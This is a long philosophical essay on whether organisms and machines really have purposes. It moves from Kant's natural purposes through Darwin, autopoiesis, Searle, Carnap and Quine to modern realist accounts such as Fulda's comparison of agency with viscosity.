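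The difficulty is choosing the theory. Swampman raises the same problem as the two engineers who agree about everything except whether a thermostat has a purpose. On the selection theory, he has no purposes because he has no history of selection, while on Mossio and Bich's theory, he has them because his organs maintain one another. Both sides can agree about his history and his organs, so examining him further could not show which theory is right.

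Part of this disagreement is about words. Tugby borrows the philosopher Justin Garson's distinction between asking why a trait is there and asking what it does. A heart is there because of selection, and what it does is help keep the body alive. Both answers can be true, and they seem to conflict only if each has to be the only meaning of "purpose".

Another dispute looks almost entirely verbal. Like Mossio and Bich, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that organisms are closed networks that produce themselves, but concluded that such systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich object that this conclusion obscures the difference between organisms and everything else. But Maturana and Varela could describe the same difference in terms of closure, without using the word "goal".

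A realist can reply that a question may involve a choice of words and still depend on the world. People used to class whales as fish, and we could still use "fish" for everything that lives in the sea and has fins. But grouping whales with mammals was a sort of discovery, because it lets us predict that they have lungs, produce milk and are warm-blooded. Similarly, the best theory of purpose would be the one whose condition picks out a natural kind, a group whose members share something that explains many of their other features. Evidence could then help us choose between the theories, though only indirectly.

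Okasha doubts that the things people call goal-directed form a natural kind. Someone who learns how a tadpole becomes a frog learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. The two processes may have little in common except that both remind people of someone pursuing an aim. Psychologists have found that people tend from a young age to see intentions where there are none, which makes this suggestion more plausible. Okasha concludes that we should give up the idea that goal-directedness is a natural kind unless an inner feature, such as representation, turns out to unite the right cases.

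That conclusion counts against the idea of a single property called purpose more than it counts against realism. Selection really did favour hearts that pumped, and cells were maintaining themselves long before anyone could describe them. A realist can therefore accept several kinds of purpose, each of which a system has or lacks regardless of what anyone thinks. But the question "Does it really have a purpose?" then no longer has one answer, and the realist has to say which kind of purpose is meant.

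Some of the disagreement then disappears. The original question was whether a system has purposes that would remain if no user, maker or observer had any use for it. On the selection and value theories, the missile has a purpose only because of the people who make or use it, so on this question both theories are compatible with Mossio and Bich's view that it has none of its own. Only field theory still clearly gives the missile a purpose of its own.

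Whether Swampman has purposes is still disputed, and a realist has to say what purposes are meant to explain. If they are meant to explain why he reaches for a glass of water, they should depend on his present state, because his lack of ancestors makes no difference to his thirst. Purposes that explain why hearts exist should instead depend on history, and Swampman's heart has no relevant history. Facts about the world make each explanation true or false, but they don't determine which one someone is asking for.

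## Can purpose be indispensable to thought without being known to exist in nature?

Immanuel Kant thought that people cannot study living things without the idea of purpose, but also cannot find out whether living things really have purposes. If he was right, the separation thesis holds in a very strong form. For organisms, the only answer to the methodological question would be to use a finalistic model alongside the causal one, and humans could not answer the metaphysical question.

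### A tree that makes itself

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant imagines a traveller who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country. He expects the traveller to conclude that a person drew it, because the wind, the sea and animals could have left so many other shapes. The hexagon is a purpose in Kant's sense, meaning that an idea of the thing helped to cause it. A rented house is another example, because the thought of the rent it would bring in led the owner to build it.

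Nobody draws or builds a tree, so Kant needs another definition for organisms. He calls a thing a natural purpose, or natural end, if it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree meets this definition in three ways. It produces other trees of its species, so the species keeps producing itself. It grows by converting the matter it absorbs into its own kind of material. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves and also depends on them, since losing them repeatedly would kill it.

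Kant refines the definition by comparing organisms with watches. In both, each part is there for the sake of the whole. But one wheel of a watch moves the next without producing it, and a watch can't replace a lost part, repair itself or produce more watches. The parts of a natural purpose have to produce each other as well as serve the whole.

Kant doesn't think a thing's usefulness to something else is enough to show that it exists for that use. The sea once left tracts of sand that suit pine trees, and snow lets Laplanders travel by sleigh, but he sees no need to suppose that the sand or the snow is there for that reason. Grass feeds cattle and cattle feed people, but this would show that grass exists for our sake only if there were a reason why people had to exist, and Kant can't find one by studying nature.

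### Two rules and two claims

Kant says that anatomists assume nothing in an animal is there in vain. An anatomist who finds flaps inside a vein will ask what they are for, guess that they stop blood from flowing backwards, and test the guess by pressing on the vein. The anatomist will also ask how the flaps grow and what pushes them shut. Kant expresses these two habits as maxims, or rules for inquiry, and considers what happens if someone mistakes them for claims about things.

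| | As a rule for inquiry | As a claim about things |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Judge the production of every material thing to be possible by mechanical laws alone | Mechanical laws alone can produce every material thing |
| Purpose | We cannot judge some products of nature in this way, and must think of them in terms of final causes | Mechanical laws alone cannot produce some material things |

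The claims contradict each other, so one must be false, but Kant thinks reason can prove neither. The rules look contradictory too, since one requires us to explain everything mechanically and the other implies that we can't. Kant avoids the conflict by reading the first rule as an instruction to pursue mechanical explanations as far as possible, since we can't have proper knowledge of nature without them. Someone can follow that instruction without asserting that nature is purely mechanical.

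Kant calls this sort of conflict between principles an antinomy, and he resolves it by distinguishing two ways of judging. In determining judgement, we have a general concept or law and apply it to a case, as when a nurse who knows what counts as a fever reads 39 degrees on a thermometer. In reflecting judgement, we have the case and are still looking for the law, like the anatomist with the flaps. Regulative principles guide this search without asserting anything about what the objects are like in themselves, whereas constitutive principles do assert this. Kant holds that natural purpose is a regulative concept, and that the antinomy appears only when people confuse rules for reflecting with claims about things.

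### Why human minds need the idea

In sections 75 to 77 of the *Critique*, Kant traces the need for purpose to a peculiarity of human understanding. We think with general concepts, which leave the details open. The concept of a tree doesn't specify how many branches a particular tree has, and the laws of motion don't specify which of countless possible arrangements matter will take. In Kant's example of a bird, nature working mechanically could have put the bird's materials together in a thousand other ways, so it looks like extraordinary luck that they form something that can fly.

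We explain a whole by its parts. In an organism, though, the parts seem to depend on the whole as much as it depends on them, and the whole can't have shaped its parts before it existed. Kant argues that we can make sense of this only by treating the organism as a purpose, which means supposing that an *idea* of the whole came first, as it does when a watchmaker plans a watch.

Kant imagines a different kind of mind that might not need this supposition. This intuitive understanding would take in a whole at once and see from it why every part has to be as it is. The bird's construction wouldn't look like luck to such a mind, so it wouldn't need a purpose to explain it. Kant claims only that the idea of such a mind involves no contradiction, not that one exists. That is enough for his argument, since our need for purpose may then come from the way we think.

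This leads him to a famous remark and a less famous qualification. It is absurd, he writes, to hope for another Newton who could explain the production of a blade of grass by laws that no intention has arranged. But it would be too presumptuous to claim that nature contains no hidden mechanism capable of producing the grass. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. The parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, and they depend on the whole.
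2. Human beings can't explain such a whole by mechanical laws alone.
3. The only alternative we can conceive is that an idea of the whole helped to cause it, which would make it a purpose.
4. So we have to use the idea of purpose when we study organisms.
5. A different kind of mind might find a sufficient mechanism, and we can't inspect the ultimate basis of nature to see whether there is one.
6. So we can't know whether organisms really are purposes.

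Kant's claim that we can't know whether organisms are purposes doesn't depend on his claim that we need the idea of purpose. Someone could decide that biology can do without the idea and still accept that nobody can rule out that organisms are purposes.

Kant leaves open the possibility that purpose exists in nature as well as in our thinking, and so avoids a mistake that critics found in his theory of space. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* explains, Adolf Trendelenburg and others objected that Kant had shown at most that space is a form of our perception, and had overlooked the possibility that it is also a property of things in themselves.

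### Did Darwin explain the blade of grass?

The biologist Ernst Haeckel thought that Kant had lacked only the idea of natural selection, and would probably have hailed Darwin as the missing Newton. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, find much the same view in the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and in most later philosophy of biology. The case for this view is strong. If birds with slightly lighter bones leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the lighter bones, birds will become well built for flight without any prior idea of a bird. Many people understand this explanation, though it is of a kind that Kant said human beings could not conceive.

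Gambarotto and Nahas sympathise with the reply that Darwin dealt with only half of Kant's definition, the fit between the parts and the whole. The other half is self-production, which, as Mossio and Bich also pointed out, selection presupposes. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, likewise deny that Darwin was the Newton of the grass blade. But biochemists have explained a great deal about how cells make their membranes and how leaves grow by starting from the parts. They still have no agreed account of how the first cells arose, but that unsolved problem is weak support for Kant's claim that no human being could *ever* understand a blade of grass mechanically.

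A defender of Kant might say that he used "mechanism" in a narrower sense. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero-Roque argued that he relied on Newton's physics, in which causes act on things from outside, and that science can now explain self-organisation in other ways. The narrower sense may make Kant's claim about mechanism literally true, but it doesn't rescue his argument, because an explanation that Newton wouldn't have recognised needn't involve a purpose.

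Darwin's theory also affects what we can know. Kant says probabilities are irrelevant here because he is concerned with judgements of pure reason. People who accept ordinary evidence needn't agree, and on that evidence it is now very unlikely that anyone's intentions shaped the bird. So if a purpose is something that an idea helped to produce, we have good reason to think organisms are not purposes, though not the kind of proof Kant wanted. The theory of selection doesn't obviously settle whether a bird that nobody designed could still have purposes of its own.

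### Can we use a principle without believing it?

A way of seeing something can be unavoidable without being a belief. Two lines of equal length, for example, look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. People still see a difference after measuring the lines, but they no longer believe the lengths differ. Purpose is a harder case because nobody can check by measurement whether organisms have it, and Kant wants us to keep using the idea while neither believing nor disbelieving that it is true of them.

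Kant compares the concept of purpose to the distinction between the possible and the actual. We need this distinction because we can think of things that may not exist, such as a house that nobody has built. An intuitive understanding would have only actual objects, so it wouldn't distinguish the two. Kant concludes that we can't think without the distinction but have no right to assume it belongs to things themselves.

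What difference does it make to withhold belief in purpose? Suppose one anatomist believes that the flaps in veins have a purpose, while another only follows the rule of looking for one. If they do the same experiments and publish the same results, Dennett would probably say that both believe the flaps have a purpose. Kant could answer that they will draw different conclusions. The believer may explain the flaps by saying that something made them on purpose, which Kant dismisses as a tautology. The other has to keep looking for a mechanism, and can't infer God's existence from the study of veins.

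This distinguishes Kant's position clearly from a belief in design, but much less clearly from the view of a biologist who believes the flaps have a function, also looks for mechanisms, and has no interest in a designer. That biologist and Kant's anatomist may disagree only when asked whether the function is *really* there.

### Guides, fictions and real features

Many modern readers take Kant to treat purpose as a heuristic, a guide to finding causal explanations. Gambarotto and Nahas point out that this is weaker than what Kant said, because researchers can choose whether to use a heuristic. Some philosophers keep the stronger claim, such as Breitenbach, who argues in *Teleology in Biology* that purpose is both a useful guide and an inevitable way for us to see living things. Gambarotto and Nahas reply that nobody has properly defended this inevitability. Its defenders would have to revive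 Kant's theory of reason or show that human psychology leaves us no choice. Evidence that people see intentions from a young age, even where there are none, suggests a strong tendency, but people can resist tendencies.

Abnormal development may provide a better argument for the stronger claim. The laws of physics apply equally to a healthy chick and a deformed one, so they give no reason to call either a failure. Embryologists seem to need some idea of how a chick is supposed to turn out. But under the selection theory of function, that standard can be based on the history of chickens, so the need for a standard doesn't show that we need Kant's idea of a whole that comes before its parts.

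Gambarotto and Nahas prefer to develop a different side of Kant. They think he saw that the purposiveness of organisms lies in self-organisation, but fell back on comparing organisms with designed things because intention was his only model of purpose. Friedrich Schelling soon proposed that organisms appear purposive because they are. Hegel praised the distinction between internal and external purpose as one of Kant's great services to philosophy. On this realist reading, Kant discovered a real feature of organisms but did not claim that it was real.

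As an account of Kant's view, this contradicts his plain statement that natural purpose is not a constitutive concept. Zammito (2006), in *Teleology Then and Now*, insists that nobody can turn Kant into a naturalist. Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, reads him as holding that we can't know that teleological judgements about living things are true. Gambarotto and Nahas don't really disagree. They say that the heuristic and realist readings both break with Kant in important ways, so their view is best understood as a proposal for correcting him.

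Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933), a German scholar of Kant, argued in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911) that an idea can be false and still be valuable. One of his examples was the infinitely small. To find the slope of the curve y = x², we can suppose that x increases by a tiny amount d. Then y increases by 2xd + d², and dividing by d gives 2x + d. Dropping the d leaves 2x, the correct slope. But we assumed that d was not zero when we divided by it and that it was zero when we dropped it, and those assumptions can't both be true.

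If purpose in organisms is a fiction in Vaihinger's sense, we know that organisms don't have it. The encyclopedia entry *Vaihinger, Hans (1852–1933)* distinguishes the fictionalist, who knows that an idea is wrong, from the sceptic, who only doubts it. Vaihinger presented Kant as an earlier user of the "as if" method, but Kant thought that nobody could prove either that nature has purposes or that it lacks them. The fictionalist therefore needs an argument that Kant doesn't provide. Darwin may provide one against the idea that somebody planned the bird, and that idea could well be a useful falsehood. It is harder to show that the bird has no ends of its own. Biologists find it useful to speak of such ends, but that isn't evidence either way.

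### How Varela changed his mind

Francisco Varela changed sides in this dispute. In Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s, he and Humberto Maturana developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn continually regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce a membrane, which holds together the molecules the reactions need. An observer may say the membrane is *for* keeping the molecules in. At this stage, Maturana and Varela regarded such talk as part of the observer's description.

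According to Gambarotto and Nahas, Varela's view changed when he discovered the work of Hans Jonas. Jonas argued that metabolism gives organisms needs that machines lack, since an organism stays alive only by constantly replacing its own matter. He also held that "life can only be known by life", and that we don't have to infer these needs from outside because we are alive ourselves and know what it is to want to go on living.

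Weber and Varela combined this with autopoiesis. A cell produces itself and will fall apart if it stops, so conditions around it can be good or bad for its survival. Sucrose, for instance, becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going. Weber and Varela conclude that even a single cell has a point of view from which things matter, and that its basic purpose is to maintain itself. Their conclusion rests on a view Varela had come to hold, that self-production is enough for purpose in something that can die, rather than on a new discovery about cells.

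Pointing to self-production can't answer Kant, because he already knew about it. Weber and Varela themselves say he anticipated the definition of autopoiesis almost literally, yet he still denied that we could know organisms to be purposes. A detailed chemical account of how a cell produces itself would count as a success for mechanical explanation, and would make the idea of purpose easier to do without.

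The step from food to a point of view is also doubtful. Sucrose helps the bacterium survive, but oxygen also sustains the candle flame. *Living systems* objects to the later view on behalf of the original theory, which treats living things, like all other natural phenomena, as occurring without goals. It argues that an organism's interactions with its surroundings don't justify the concepts of purpose that Varela's successors use.

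Jonas's appeal to experience is new. It works well against someone who denies that there are any purposes, since that person is presumably trying to convince us of something. But Kant never doubted that people act for purposes. He said we think about organisms by a distant analogy with our own purposive action, and he accepted this analogy as a guide to research, not as proof that organisms are purposive.

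Weber and Varela think we have more than an analogy, because we are organisms too. They even suggest that being alive gives us the intuitive understanding that Kant denied to human beings. This seems too strong. Kant's intuitive mind would see from the whole organism why each part has to be as it is. Someone who is thirsty knows that they want water, but they can't learn from the feeling how their kidneys work, or whether their kidney cells have purposes. If being alive doesn't reveal whether our own cells have purposes, it is unlikely to reveal whether a bacterium does.

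A better answer to Kant is to reject his assumption that every purpose starts as an idea in some mind. If a system can have a purpose just by keeping itself in existence, biologists can find out which systems have purposes without investigating the ultimate basis of nature. The organisational theory takes this approach, with a more exact account of self-maintenance. (Gambarotto and Nahas report that few researchers still defend autopoiesis in its original form.) Kant could accept the biology and reply that this isn't what he meant by a purpose. He would then have to explain why his meaning is the one that matters, which is harder now that natural selection offers another explanation of apparent design.

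Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, ask separately whether an organism-centred idea of purpose would improve biology and how it would change our conception of nature. Weber and Varela expected the idea to do both. Their argument from experience bears mainly on our conception of nature, since a biochemist can study how a bacterium uses sucrose without deciding whether the bacterium has a point of view.

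## Does the question of real purpose lie outside what models can settle?

Someone can reject Kant's reasons for thinking that we will never know whether organisms have purposes and still doubt that any model could answer the question. Four arguments support this doubt, but they would not all prove the same thing.

A model of a thermostat's behaviour leaves many questions open, for different reasons. It doesn't include who owns the thermostat, but a receipt would show that. If nobody measured the room's temperature at noon on some day last century, there is a fact about what it was, but probably nobody can discover it. And the question of whether the thermostat is *really* to the left of the door, regardless of where anyone is standing, has no answer, because "left" only makes sense from a point of view.

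Whether the thermostat really has a purpose could likewise be a question we can't answer with models but could answer some other way, a question we can't answer by any means, or an empty question. If Kant's argument worked, we could not answer the same question about organisms by any means.

### When both kinds of model fit

The simplest of the four arguments relies on the fact that people can often model the same system with or without a goal.

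1. A causal model and a finalistic model can both fit everything that a system does.
2. We can judge a model only by how well it fits what the system does.
3. So we can't use models to find out whether the system has a purpose.

The theorems about interchangeable descriptions support the first premise. The second is much harder to defend because scientists also prefer simpler models, look inside the systems they study, and interfere with them to see what changes.

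Two delivery robots might take the same route to a hospital pharmacy every morning. A technician opens them and finds a list of turns in the first, and a floor plan and the pharmacy's coordinates in the second. If a trolley blocks the corridor, the first robot stops, but the second finds a way round. If the technician replaces the pharmacy's coordinates with those of the laundry, the second robot goes there instead. On ordinary mornings, "it follows a list" and "it heads for the pharmacy" fit both robots equally well, but the technician now knows which description suits which robot.

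Without simplicity as a standard, we would have to give up claims about much more than purposes. Every dinosaur fossil fits the hypothesis that somebody carved and buried it. Palaeontologists reject that hypothesis because it is far too complicated, and nobody concludes that we can't know whether dinosaurs existed.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the two accounts of the fossils contradict each other, whereas causal and finalistic models usually don't. A causal model of the robot with the floor plan includes its coordinates and motors, but doesn't rule out that the robot is trying to reach the pharmacy. A finalistic model that gives only an as-if description doesn't imply that it is. We then don't need to choose between the models on grounds of simplicity, and two people could accept both but disagree about whether the robot really has a purpose.

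This seems right, but the two people now disagree about what a purpose is, rather than because two models fit the same behaviour. If having a purpose means representing a destination that guides one's movements, the causal model is enough to show that the robot has one, even though the model doesn't contain the word "goal". If it means needing something in order to survive, a causal model could show that the robot has none.

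Even if the argument were sound, it would prove only that models cannot settle the question. Someone could still hope to answer it another way, perhaps by reflecting, as Jonas did, on what it is like to be alive.

### Does the goal belong to the observer?

A modeller has to make several decisions before a finalistic model can give any result, and some philosophers conclude that the goal comes from the modeller.

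1. To build a finalistic model, someone has to choose where the system ends and which variables to consider.
2. Different choices lead to different goals, or to none.
3. Whatever depends on an observer's choices belongs to the observer and not to the system.
4. So the goals in finalistic models belong to the observer.

The first two premises are plausible. A thermostat looked like an agent when the modeller left it out of the causal graph, and like a mechanism when the modeller included it. Theories of self-maintenance have a similar problem. *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?* reports Samuel Cusimano and Beckett Sterner's worry that what counts as a constraint varies with the researcher's interests. A candle flame might then have closure of constraints under one description and lack it under another, and there may be no complete description to settle the matter.

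The third premise is the weak one, as temperature shows. Someone measuring the air temperature in a room has to decide where to hold the thermometer, how long to wait, and which scale to use, but they can't then choose the reading. If the air is at 18 degrees Celsius near the floor and 24 near the ceiling, the reading at the floor will be 18, or 64.4 in Fahrenheit, and no scale will make the floor and the ceiling equally warm.

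The best reply to the comparison with temperature is that people can convert one temperature scale into another, for example by multiplying degrees Celsius by 1.8 and adding 32 to get Fahrenheit. No formula converts "this thermostat is trying to keep the room warm" into "this thermostat is trying to avoid the disaster that would follow any unusual click", though both interpretations fit the thermostat's behaviour. So the comparison helps realists only if they can find something that stays the same across all reasonable choices of interpretation.

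Models can probably settle the question in some cases. If someone changes the temperature at a thermostat's sensor, the device counteracts the change, wherever they draw the boundary of the system. Kertész argues that the functions of an organism's parts are also independent of anyone's interests, because the parts maintain one another. A dog will die if its heart stops, even if vets disagree about whether the bacteria in its gut are part of the dog.

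### Searle's screwdriver

The philosopher John Searle had a more general reason for saying that functions come from observers. He distinguished a thing's intrinsic features, which it has whether or not anyone uses it or thinks about it, from its observer-relative features, which depend on users or observers. A screwdriver's mass is intrinsic, but its being a screwdriver is observer-relative, because it is one only if people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes 2003) quotes Searle's conclusion that functions "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative".

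Searle meant this to cover hearts as well as tools. On his view, it is an intrinsic fact that hearts pump blood and that animals die when their hearts stop. But calling pumping the heart's *function* adds a judgment that survival matters, and we supply that judgment. If people valued thumping noises most, they would say that the heart's function was to thump. A selection theorist will answer that the thumping still wouldn't explain why there are hearts. Searle could accept this, and also that selection favoured pumping, because his objection was that such causal facts aren't enough to make pumping what the heart is *for*.

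However, not every purpose can be observer-relative. A screwdriver may get its purpose from someone who wants to tighten a screw. If that person's wanting also depended only on how an observer regarded them, that observer's attitude would depend on a further observer, and so on without end. As Preston explains, Searle avoided this regress by counting the content of a mental state as intrinsic rather than observer-relative. On this view, people have real purposes and thermostats do not. The distinction is less helpful for a worm or a bacterium, because we would first have to know whether it has a mind.

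Searle's parallel argument about computers is closer to the dispute about goals. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that brains are digital computers in a trivial sense, because one can describe almost anything in computational terms. He said the separate question of whether brains are *intrinsically* computers "has not so far been given a clear sense", but allowed that someone might give it one.

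A stricter definition of computation could exclude the trivial cases, just as restricting the permitted goals excludes the doom environment. But Preston reports that Searle considered a second point more fundamental. Computation is defined by syntax, the rules for handling symbols, and on Searle's view nothing is a symbol except to an observer. A stricter definition wouldn't change that. A parallel argument about goals would have to show that something essential to the idea of a goal also depends on observers. Modellers' choices alone don't show this, as the thermometer example demonstrated.

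If the goals in our models belonged to us, a system might still have purposes that finalistic models can't detect, so models couldn't answer the question. Searle makes the stronger claim that things without minds have no functions of their own, which answers the question at least for those things. His remark about computers suggests instead that asking what something intrinsically is may be empty until somebody explains what "intrinsically" means.

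### Success and failure

Purposes also seem to involve standards. A dog that digs in the wrong place has made a mistake, but a stone makes no mistake wherever it rolls. Some philosophers think no model could capture this difference.

1. A system that has a purpose can succeed or fail.
2. Models describe only what happens, or what would happen in other circumstances.
3. Nothing about success or failure follows from such descriptions.
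4. So no model can show that a system has a purpose.

A finalistic model measures error against a standard that the modeller supplies, so including one does not contradict the second premise, though it may appear to. If a room is at 17 degrees, a model with a goal of 20 gives an error of 3, while a model with a goal of 17 gives an error of zero. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that the thermostat has failed at anything.

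According to Kertész, this difficulty about norms was a large part of why people generally considered the cybernetic account of goals a failure by the 1980s. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that goals require their means, whereas mechanisms produce their effects, and gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle jumps left, the cheetah has to turn left to catch it, and turning right would be a mistake. A description of the cheetah's nerves and muscles can explain either turn equally well, but nothing in that description makes either turn a mistake.

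The usual objection is that facts about history or self-maintenance can supply the standard. On the selection theory, for example, a diseased heart is defective because of what earlier hearts did. According to Kertész, some selection theorists count only what a trait has recently done for survival, so that an organ isn't defective for failing to do something that stopped aiding survival long ago.

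A new mutation creates the opposite problem, because it can be useful before selection has acted on it. For this reason, Kertész prefers to base norms on self-maintenance. On this view, a part is good for the organism from the start if it helps to keep the organism going, and bad for it if it interferes.

Someone who accepts the argument from norms can reply that these are still only facts about what leads to what. A dog's heart must pump for the dog to stay alive, but it must stop for the dog to decompose, so why should the first requirement set the standard? A self-maintenance theorist will point out that the dog's organs work together to keep it alive, while nothing in the dog is organised to make it decompose. But this is also a description of what happens, and that person can still ask why organs ought to achieve whatever they work towards.

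The critic may be asking for too much. A burglar who drops the crowbar on a stone floor has made a mistake, although nobody else thinks the burglary ought to succeed, because the standard comes from the burglar's goal. According to Fulda, an action is required if the system has a certain goal and the action is necessary for reaching it in the circumstances, or at least no worse than any alternative. We can therefore work out what would count as a failure from the goal and the circumstances, without adding any moral facts.

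The third premise therefore depends on whether having a goal is a matter of what happens and what would happen. That is close to the original question, so the argument from norms gives the separation thesis little independent support. The argument is stronger against someone who agrees with Bedau that a goal has to be good for something, because a model of behaviour doesn't include what is good.

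If the argument were sound, models could not answer the question, but a theory of value might. Only someone who thinks that nobody can know what is good or bad for anything could conclude that nothing can answer it.

### Questions inside and outside a framework

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, thought that many old disputes about what is real had no content. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) describes a linguistic framework as a way of speaking about some kind of thing, with rules for forming and testing statements. Internal questions arise within a framework. We can answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking, and "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" by calculating. External questions are about whether the whole system is real, such as whether there are any material things or numbers at all.

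Carnap saw no way to answer an external question as philosophers usually mean it. To be real in the scientific sense is to have a place within the system, and the system can't have a place within itself. He gives the example "Are there (really) space-time points?" Within the language of physics, the answer is trivially yes. The question might instead be a misleading way of asking whether to adopt that language, which is something we decide rather than discover. Or it might be about how useful the language would be. That is a factual question, but usefulness comes in degrees, so "real or not?" is the wrong way to ask it.

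Carnap was writing about things like numbers, properties and physical objects, but we can easily apply his reasoning to purposes.

1. A question has theoretical content only if the people who disagree about it can agree on what would count as evidence.
2. A framework for speaking about purposes provides rules of evidence, but the metaphysical question is whether a system has a purpose regardless of any framework.
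3. People who disagree about that question have no shared rules of evidence.
4. So the question is either a practical one about which framework to adopt, or it has no theoretical content.

If engineers agree to say that a device has a goal whenever it passes Powers's test, they can quickly find out whether a thermostat has one. A colleague who accepts their results may still ask whether it *really* has a goal, without wanting another experiment. Carnap imagines two philosophers who disagree in this way about whether numbers are real, and he can't think of any evidence that both would consider relevant.

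On Carnap's view, the success of finalistic models would be a reason to go on using them, but not evidence that purposes are real. Denying that purposes are real would also be as empty as asserting it. He points out that the Vienna Circle, the group in which logical empiricism began, rejected both the claim that the external world is real and the claim that it isn't. By the same reasoning, someone who insists that a thermostat *merely* behaves as if it had a purpose says nothing more meaningful than someone who insists that the purpose is real.

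If this argument is sound, the metaphysical question is empty because there is no hidden fact to discover. If people who ask it are really deciding which framework to use, they are asking the methodological question in different words.

### Giving the question some content

Carnap called an external question a "pseudo-question" only until both sides agreed on an interpretation that gave it content. Realists can therefore respond by offering one that both sides could accept, and some recent work tries to do this for purposes. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, argues that nobody is entitled to say science has eliminated real purposes without a clear idea of what they would be. Kodaj looks for a definition on which purposes belong to things themselves and conflict with the usual physicalist view of nature.

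Several accounts of real purpose fail. One is that seeds are literally trying to become trees, as a person might try to become a doctor. This makes sense, but it isn't what most believers in natural purposes have meant. Another, that a thing has a purpose if it has a power directed at some effect, is too broad, because an electron has the power to repel other electrons but doesn't do so for the sake of anything.

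John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan proposed a more precise definition, using the example of a rock that seeks the centre of the Earth. Roughly, the rock always moves in whatever way will bring it closer to the centre fastest over the next moment. If there is a bucket underneath, the rock falls into it, even if going round the bucket would have got it to the centre sooner.

Kodaj's counterexample is an imaginary Moon Stone. Every five seconds it jumps 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance to the Moon, or the whole way if it is within a kilometre. Starting from the Earth, it lands on the Moon on its third jump, after fifteen seconds. Between jumps, it moves exactly like Hawthorne and Nolan's rock. Their definition therefore implies that it is aiming at the centre of the Earth throughout those fifteen seconds, when it is plainly aiming at the Moon, if it is aiming at anything.

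Hawthorne and Nolan's definition gives the question content, because we can investigate whether real stones move as it describes. Kodaj reports that they don't. But Kodaj rejected the definition without using any observation, relying instead on readers to agree about where the Moon Stone is aiming. Carnap could say that these readers are only deciding how to use the word "aim". A realist could answer that they already share a concept of aiming and can recognise cases of it before anyone has defined it.

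### Quine's attack on the division

In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, Quine (1951) rejects Carnap's division between internal and external questions, arguing that it depends partly on a trivial matter of notation. If mathematicians reserve the letter *n* for numbers, "there is an *n*" looks like a statement about the whole framework. If they use *x* for everything, "there is an *x* that is a number" has the same form as "there is an *x* that is a black swan", which is an ordinary statement of fact. Quine's point fits purposes well, because "some systems have purposes" already resembles "some swans are black" in ascribing a property to things that everyone agrees exist.

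Quine's deeper objection was to the distinction between analytic truths, which depend only on meaning, and synthetic truths, which depend on facts. "All bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to be analytic, and "most bachelors rent their homes" synthetic. Carnap needed this distinction to separate the rules of a framework from the discoveries people make within it. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) begins by calling belief in the distinction a dogma.

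Quine held that experience tests science as a whole, and that statements differ only in how far they are from observation. If biologists found that nearly everything that passes Powers's test also learns from its mistakes, they might stop saying that thermostats have goals. Carnap would ask whether they had changed a rule or made a discovery. On Quine's view, that question need not have a definite answer, and questions about what exists are "on a par with questions of natural science".

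Quine agreed that people choose a framework for its convenience, provided we say the same of every scientific hypothesis. On this view, systems have purposes if our best overall theory of the world includes purposes. We have no higher standard to appeal to, so the question doesn't lie beyond science. If Quine is right, the separation thesis is false, because a sufficiently broad answer to the methodological question also answers the metaphysical one.

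Philosophers still disagree about how far Quine undermined Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched, although they did much to turn philosophers against the distinction. Part of Carnap's case does seem to survive. If two engineers agree about every fact concerning a thermostat but disagree about whether it really has a purpose, they can see without a theory of analytic truth that no experiment would settle their dispute. Quine could answer that few general claims can be tested one at a time. One engineer's view of thermostats might fit better with what we believe about rats and people, which would be a reason to prefer it, though perhaps a weak one.

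### As real as viscosity?

Many realists take from Quine the principle that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require. Fulda applies this principle to biology and compares the agency of organisms to viscosity, a liquid's resistance to flowing.

Viscosity comes from friction between molecules, but engineers can use it without knowing about molecules. If two flat plates, each 10 centimetres square, have a one-millimetre layer of liquid between them, the force needed to slide one over the other is the viscosity times the area times the speed, divided by the thickness. At 10 centimetres a second, water resists with about a thousandth of a newton. Honey 10,000 times as viscous resists with about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a kilogram of sugar. One number replaces a great deal of molecular detail, and the formula treats the liquid as if it were continuous and had no molecules.

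Nobody thinks viscosity is only a useful way of speaking, even though we can't define it by listing the molecules that produce it. Honey, water and milk have very different molecules, so physicists define viscosity, like density and surface tension, by how liquids behave at a large scale. Viscosity also has no sharp boundary, since no particular number of molecules is the minimum for a liquid.

Fulda contrasts viscosity with oxygen. An atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons, so its inner structure determines what it is. Someone who expects purpose to resemble oxygen will look for an inner structure that all purposive systems share, and will probably doubt that purpose is real if nobody finds one. But it is a mistake to look for such a structure if purpose resembles viscosity.

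Fulda's main biological example is a bacterium swimming towards glucose. A chemical account explains how it produced the movements it made. But if one pathway had failed, or if the glucose had been somewhere else, the bacterium would have done something different that still led to food. Fulda thinks we need the goal to explain this, and that experimenters can test the explanation by changing the circumstances and checking whether the bacterium adjusts how it reaches the food. This doesn't imply that bacteria think, and Fulda (2017) had already concluded in *Natural Agency* that they are agents but not cognitive ones.

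A property can be real even if we can describe everything that produces it. A complete molecular model would predict how honey flows, but that is no reason to doubt that viscosity exists. This comparison is a good reply to anyone who argues that a bacterium has no real purpose because a complete chemical model would include the alternative pathways and predict when the bacterium would use them.

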